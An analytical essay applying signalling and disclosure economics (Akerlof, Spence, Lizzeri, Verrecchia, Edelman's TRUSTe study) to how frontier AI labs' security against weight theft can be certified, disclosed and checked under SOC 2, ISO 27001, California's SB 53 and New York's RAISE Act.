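Few outsiders will read an auditor's full report. Customers, investors and most officials must judge a lab's security from a certificate or a few paragraphs on its website. Either one is evidence of good security only if a careless lab would find it hard to produce.

### Why buyers do not pay for care they cannot see

The economist George Akerlof described the underlying problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using second-hand cars. A seller knows whether a car is sound and a buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers a price that reflects the average car. Owners of sound cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average car on sale gets worse, so buyers lower their offers, and in the extreme case nobody trades.

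Careful AI labs are unlikely to leave the market, but they can stop being careful. Suppose a lab's customers would together pay $100 million a year more if they knew its security was good, and good security costs $60 million a year. If customers think half of all labs are careful but can't tell which, they will pay each lab about $50 million extra. A careful lab then loses $10 million on its security, while a careless one keeps the whole $50 million. Labs cut back on security, customers notice that it is poor across the industry, and the extra payment disappears, even though a careful lab and its customers could have shared a gain of $40 million.

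Akerlof suggested guarantees, brand names and licensing as remedies when buyers can't judge quality. A lab could guarantee to compensate customers after a breach, but the guarantee is worth little if the lab can't pay or nobody discovers the breach. Undiscovered breaches weaken brand names too, because customers can punish a lab only for the breaches they hear about. Licensing requires somebody to inspect the labs. A certificate lets a customer rely on an inspection that somebody else has done.

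### When a certificate separates careful labs from careless ones

Michael Spence worked out the necessary condition in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). His main example was education. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but if able people find it easier to get a degree, a degree can identify them even if it taught them nothing useful. Economists call such an act a signal, meaning an observable act that is informative because the wrong sort of person, or a careless lab, would find it too costly to copy. For a security certificate the condition is

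cost to a careful lab < value of the certificate < cost to a careless lab.

Suppose a certificate brings a lab $100 million in extra profit and costs a careful lab $20 million. For customers to tell careful labs from careless ones by the certificate, it must cost a careless lab more than $100 million. If it cost a careless lab $60 million, both kinds of lab would buy it, and customers would learn nothing from it.

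The examination has to make the certificate cost more for a careless lab than for a careful one. A careful lab already keeps logs and removes old accounts, so it pays only for the examiners and the paperwork. A careless lab must either build all this or fake it. If a consultant can write convincing policies and forms for $25 million, the certificate fails Spence's condition. A penalty can restore the cost difference. If examiners expose one fake in five and exposure costs the lab $400 million, the average cost of faking rises from $25 million to $105 million.

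A certificate can also give a lab a reason to work harder. The example lab, whose numbers are illustrative, spends $150 million a year on security when left alone. If $100 million of business depends on the certificate and the paperwork costs $20 million, the toughest standard the lab would choose to meet would require about $323 million of security spending. That would cut its yearly chance of a breach from 10% to 5.4%. A $2 billion fine for breaches, with one breach in five detected, raised its spending to only $169 million.

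However, this assumes that customers will pay $100 million to protect model weights. A company that uses a lab's model cares a lot about its own data, but has much less reason to pay to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights, because that theft would mostly harm other people. A certificate meant to reassure customers will therefore probably focus on the security of their data.

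A government is an unusual customer because it also has to deal with the wider harm. One regime outlined by Mitch and colleagues would authorise AI developers to sell to federal agencies if they adopt secure practices and pass an outside assessment. Requirements would rise with the sensitivity of the data, and officials could suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Mitch and colleagues rated the idea middling for security because a lab could avoid the requirements by forgoing federal work. The example lab would need at least $470 million a year in profit from federal business to justify meeting the public's full standard and doing the paperwork.

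An industry-run certificate received a lower rating. A consortium of labs would write the standard, list certified members in a public register and expel those that fell short. The labs' own engineers would know which requirements were practical, and companies might take the rules more seriously if they had helped to write them. But a lab that refused to join would suffer little beyond some embarrassment, so the consortium would be tempted to keep the standard low.

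### Why a certificate does not bind tomorrow's effort

Spence's theory is about hidden information, such as a graduate's ability. That ability will still be there a year after the exam, so the degree remains informative. Security effort is a hidden action, which a lab can reduce as soon as the examiners leave. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose examining slow-moving matters, such as governance, at intervals and using automated monitoring for settings that change constantly.

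A certificate can still influence later effort if the lab fears losing it. Suppose a certificate requires the example lab to put in $250 million of effort, and the business it wins and the paperwork are as before. The lab gains about $47 million a year by holding the certificate honestly. If it drops back to $150 million of effort and nobody notices, it gains $80 million that year instead. At an interest rate of 10%, if the lab would lose the certificate for good, a yearly chance of about 7% of being caught is enough to keep it honest. If it could earn the certificate back after a year, the chance would have to be about 79%. Certifiers who want to influence daily effort therefore need to make withdrawal a lasting punishment and be willing to use it on paying clients.

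### Why a certifier may reveal very little

Even a competent and honest certifier may prefer to withhold most of what it learns. Alessandro Lizzeri showed this in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), which models a monopoly certifier that can measure quality perfectly. The certifier announces a fee and a rule for what it will publish, and sellers then decide whether to buy certification.

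Suppose the security of many labs is worth between $0 and $100 million to customers, spread evenly over that range. If the certifier publishes exactly how much each certified lab's security is worth, customers will pay each uncertified lab the average for that group, so a lab buys a certificate only if its security is worth more than that average plus the fee. The certifier earns most by charging $25 million. A lab whose security is worth $50 million is then indifferent, because it would have $25 million left after the fee and would get the same amount, the average for the labs below it, without a certificate. The better half of the labs pay, so the certifier earns an average of $12.5 million per lab, including those that don't pay.

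Now suppose the certifier publishes only the names of the labs that came to it. Customers assume the worst of any lab not on the list and pay it nothing extra. If every lab is on the list, customers learn nothing from it and pay each lab the average, $50 million. Even the worst lab gains by paying a fee slightly below that, so the certifier earns almost $50 million per lab, about four times as much as before.

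If the worst products harm buyers, the certifier does better to set a minimum standard that screens them out. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. That result depends on buyers noticing which certifiers are informative. If they don't, labs can shop for a lenient certifier, as Indian factories did when they chose their own pollution auditors.

A regulator could require certifiers to publish a grade, such as one of RAND's five security levels, and a list of what the examiners tested, so that a lab that barely passed no longer looks the same as one that did far better.

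### What happened with TRUSTe's seals

In the early 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that charged them up to $7,999 a year. The US Federal Trade Commission had endorsed such schemes in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with seals were more trustworthy than sites without them.

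Edelman compared the membership lists of TRUSTe and a rival, BBBOnLine, with the company SiteAdvisor's safety ratings for about half a million of the most visited websites. SiteAdvisor's software had visited each site, entered a different email address in every form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed every program it found on a separate virtual computer to check for spyware.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
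|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. But 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones. The difference remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type. It was smaller but still statistically significant among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

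Edelman attributed this to adverse selection, as in Akerlof's car market. TRUSTe relied heavily on what applicants said about themselves, so untrustworthy sites could easily get the seal, and they had the most to gain from it. Enforcement was weak too. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had withdrawn only two certificates in ten years. Based on Edelman's figures for past membership, an untrustworthy site had less than a 1% chance of losing its seal in a given year, far below the 7% in the example above.

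The seals also seem to have become less reliable over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members was untrustworthy in January 1998, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members were by January 2006. Edelman judged earlier members by their later behaviour, so the older figures are rough, but the trend fits the organisation's history. Reputable companies founded TRUSTe, and less reputable ones could profit from the founders' reputation if the public was slow to notice who joined afterwards.

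TRUSTe (2006) had rejected an earlier version of these findings, saying that its process was rigorous, that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every certified site had to change something first. Both accounts could be true, because a certifier that rejects 12% of its applicants can still end up with bad members if its applicants are worse than average. A better objection is that TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict junk mail or spyware, so Edelman marked sites down for things the seal had never covered. Visitors who saw the seal were unlikely to know that. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

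BBBOnLine checked its applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Its members did better overall, but there were only 287 of them, so the difference could be chance. The difference also disappeared when Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads. The scheme had a backlog of applicants and later stopped accepting new ones. A frontier AI certifier would have an easier task in one respect, because it would examine only about a dozen companies.

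### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 examine

AI labs already hold general security certificates. Anthropic and OpenAI offer business customers a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate, and Google has both for its cloud services. Companies in many industries have them, often because large customers won't sign a contract without them.

| | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the company | An accounting firm | A certification body |
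| Main question | Do the company's controls meet criteria set by the American Institute of CPAs? | Does the company have a working system for finding and managing information-security risks? |
| Period | Type 1 covers one date; Type 2 covers several months or a year | Three years, with yearly visits |
| What customers see | A detailed report, usually under a confidentiality agreement | A short certificate that states its scope |

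These examinations do provide some information. For a Type 2 report, an auditor might pick 25 employees who left during the year and check that the company closed their accounts on time. Because this is evidence of what staff did over a period, it is better evidence than a written policy. A regulator would have good reason to worry about a frontier lab that couldn't pass.

But neither is designed to show whether a lab could resist an attack by a state. The company chooses which systems to submit, so it may include the product its customers use and leave out the research cluster where staff handle unreleased weights. The auditor checks whether controls exist and work as the company describes them, but doesn't spend months trying to steal a model. ISO 27001 also lets managers accept a risk, so a lab could record theft by an intelligence service as too expensive to prevent and still earn its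 certificate.

Since the leading labs all hold both certificates, a regulator can't use them to rank those labs. The certificates also don't rule out basic mistakes. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in March 2026 a misconfigured content management system made information about Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model public, and that the company exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, later that month. A customer can't take a SOC 2 report as proof that a lab can keep its weights from China, just as a visitor couldn't take TRUSTe's seal as proof that a website had no spyware.

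### What silence reveals

A lab could also publish evidence about its security directly. Two papers from 1981, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom, imply that nearly every lab should do so even if no law requires it. Suppose that security quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that customers pay in proportion to the quality they expect, and that a lab can prove its quality at no cost but can't lie. If all labs are silent, customers expect a quality of 0.5, so every lab above 0.5 gains by publishing its proof. The remaining silent labs average 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish too, and this continues until only the worst lab is silent. Economists call this unravelling, and it means customers should assume that a silent lab has poor security.

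Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that unravelling stops if disclosure has a cost. Let the cost be 0.2. A lab of quality q gets q − 0.2 if it discloses. If all labs below some level t keep quiet, customers value each of them at the average, t/2. The lab exactly at t is indifferent, so

t − 0.2 = t/2, which gives t = 0.4.

Labs below 0.4 stay silent, and customers value them at 0.2. Each further 0.1 in the cost of disclosure silences another fifth of the labs, and at a cost of 0.5 no lab discloses.

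Much of the harm from disclosing an AI lab's security measures comes from attackers, who can also read what the lab publishes. A list of the products a lab uses to monitor its network, for instance, would save an intelligence service weeks of work. A lab with good security may therefore stay silent, although in Verrecchia's model silent labs still have worse security on average than labs that disclose.

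That inference is weaker if the cost of disclosure varies between labs. Suppose disclosure costs 0.1 for half of the labs and 0.5 for the other half, which skilled state hackers are watching, and customers can't tell which half a lab belongs to. By the same reasoning, low-cost labs stay silent below about 0.46 and high-cost labs below about 0.86. Customers will value every silent lab at 0.36, even though some of them are among the most secure. A lab with the most valuable weights may well have the best security and also the most reason not to describe it.

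A regulator can reduce the harm that disclosure does to a lab by asking for facts that help customers more than attackers. For example, a lab could disclose that it reads 95% of serious alerts within an hour without revealing the rule that triggers an alert, which would be much more useful to a thief. The regulator can also ask for sensitive facts in private. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies publish a summary or redacted version of an audit and give the full version to the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators. In the model, reducing the harm from disclosure from 0.2 to 0.05 would lower the share of labs that stay silent from 40% to 10%.

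### What California and New York make labs publish

Both states now require some of this previously voluntary disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a certain size to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or copying by insiders or outsiders, and how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards.

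The developer must publish its framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although a statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt.

Developers may redact what they must to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what sort of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. This is a sensible compromise because attackers don't get the details, but an investigator who obtained the full text after a breach could compare what the lab wrote with what it did.

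New York's RAISE Act will impose nearly the same duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the protection of unreleased weights among the subjects a framework must cover. A specialist in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* expected developers to redact these frameworks more heavily than the reports they publish with each new model, because the frameworks contain more information about security.

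A lab must describe its approach to security in its framework, but it can choose how precisely. Suppose one lab writes that its staff will read every serious alert within an hour, and another writes that it monitors its systems for suspicious activity. If nobody reads the alerts one Sunday, the first lab has broken its framework and may owe up to $1 million, while the second has probably done nothing wrong. Because a lab must comply with what it writes, a cautious lawyer has a reason to remove the details that would make the framework informative.

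The ban on false statements is useful because the unravelling argument works only if labs can't lie. But the penalties are small. If a false claim about security wins a lab $100 million of business, the state would have to prove at least 100 violations at $1 million each to cancel the gain. A lab's lawyers may worry more about lawsuits from customers or shareholders who relied on the statement.

New York may be able to do more about vagueness. The amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department already makes banks and insurers file a yearly statement, signed by senior executives, on whether they comply with its cybersecurity rules. If its powers allow, it could require each AI lab to report a few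 comparable figures, such as how many people can copy the weights, how long serious alerts go unread, and when outside testers last tried to break in. The labs could send the more sensitive figures to the department alone.

### Which of the labs' commitments anyone can check

The labs had published security commitments before these laws existed, and some of their statements are specific. *Closing the AI Security Gap* highlights two controls in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. One is binary allowlisting, which stops a computer from running any program that isn't on an approved list. The other limits how fast data can leave the company's network, so a thief would need longer to copy a large file of weights. The essay found less public detail about OpenAI's controls.

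The next table sorts several real statements by how someone could test them. The statements about Anthropic's July 2027 goal and Google's Gemini 2.5 appeared earlier, in the discussion of what a regulator can observe.

| Statement | Could the public check it? | Could an inspector inside the lab check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic allows only approved programs to run | No | Yes, by trying to run an unapproved one on a sample of machines |
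| Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its network | No | Yes, by trying to send out a large dummy file |
| Anthropic will complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027 | Only whether the company announces it on time | Partly, by counting finished items, though the company decides what a strong majority is |
| OpenAI will add safeguards during development for models that reach, or that it expects to reach, its "Critical" capability level | No | Partly; an inspector could see whether OpenAI made a forecast, but has no list of safeguards to compare with |
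| Google's security for Gemini 2.5 is aligned with RAND's level 2 | No | Only roughly, since a failed break-in doesn't prove that most others would fail |

Outsiders can check almost nothing in the table, even when the statement is precise. An inspector could test the first two statements in a day, but could not settle the others even with more time inside the lab, because their wording leaves too much to the company's judgment. Precise claims are therefore most useful when a regulator has the right to send an inspector to test them.

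OpenAI's commitment is better than most in that it applies to models "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". It therefore covers models that only employees use, which may be the ones most worth stealing. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that OpenAI may never test whether some internal models have reached the Critical level, and that others may be more dangerous than anything it has released and still fall short of that level. In either case the extra safeguards wouldn't apply.

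Unflattering statements are often the most believable. Anthropic, for example, gained no obvious commercial advantage by saying in August that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or the most skilled state hackers. A regulator can give such an admission much more weight than a general assurance that security is a priority.

The history of that admission also shows that a lab can change its commitments. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its stricter "ASL-3" protections to exclude sophisticated insiders, including employees with access to systems that process the weights. About a week later, it announced that it was applying those protections to a new model. Anthropic described the change to the standard as minor. It may have been a realistic correction, since stopping such people is very hard, but the company met a standard that it had just made easier.

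Other labs' frameworks allow something similar. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind's framework recommends stronger security for models with more dangerous capabilities, but says the company's adoption of these measures may depend on whether others do the same. Each lab has a reasonable argument, because a thief can steal a similar model from whichever lab has the weakest security. But if all of them reason this way, one lab's decision to relax its security could release the others from their commitments.

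SB 53 lets a lab weaken its framework as long as it publishes and justifies any material change. The lab is the first to judge which changes are material, so a regulator should keep every version and compare them itself.
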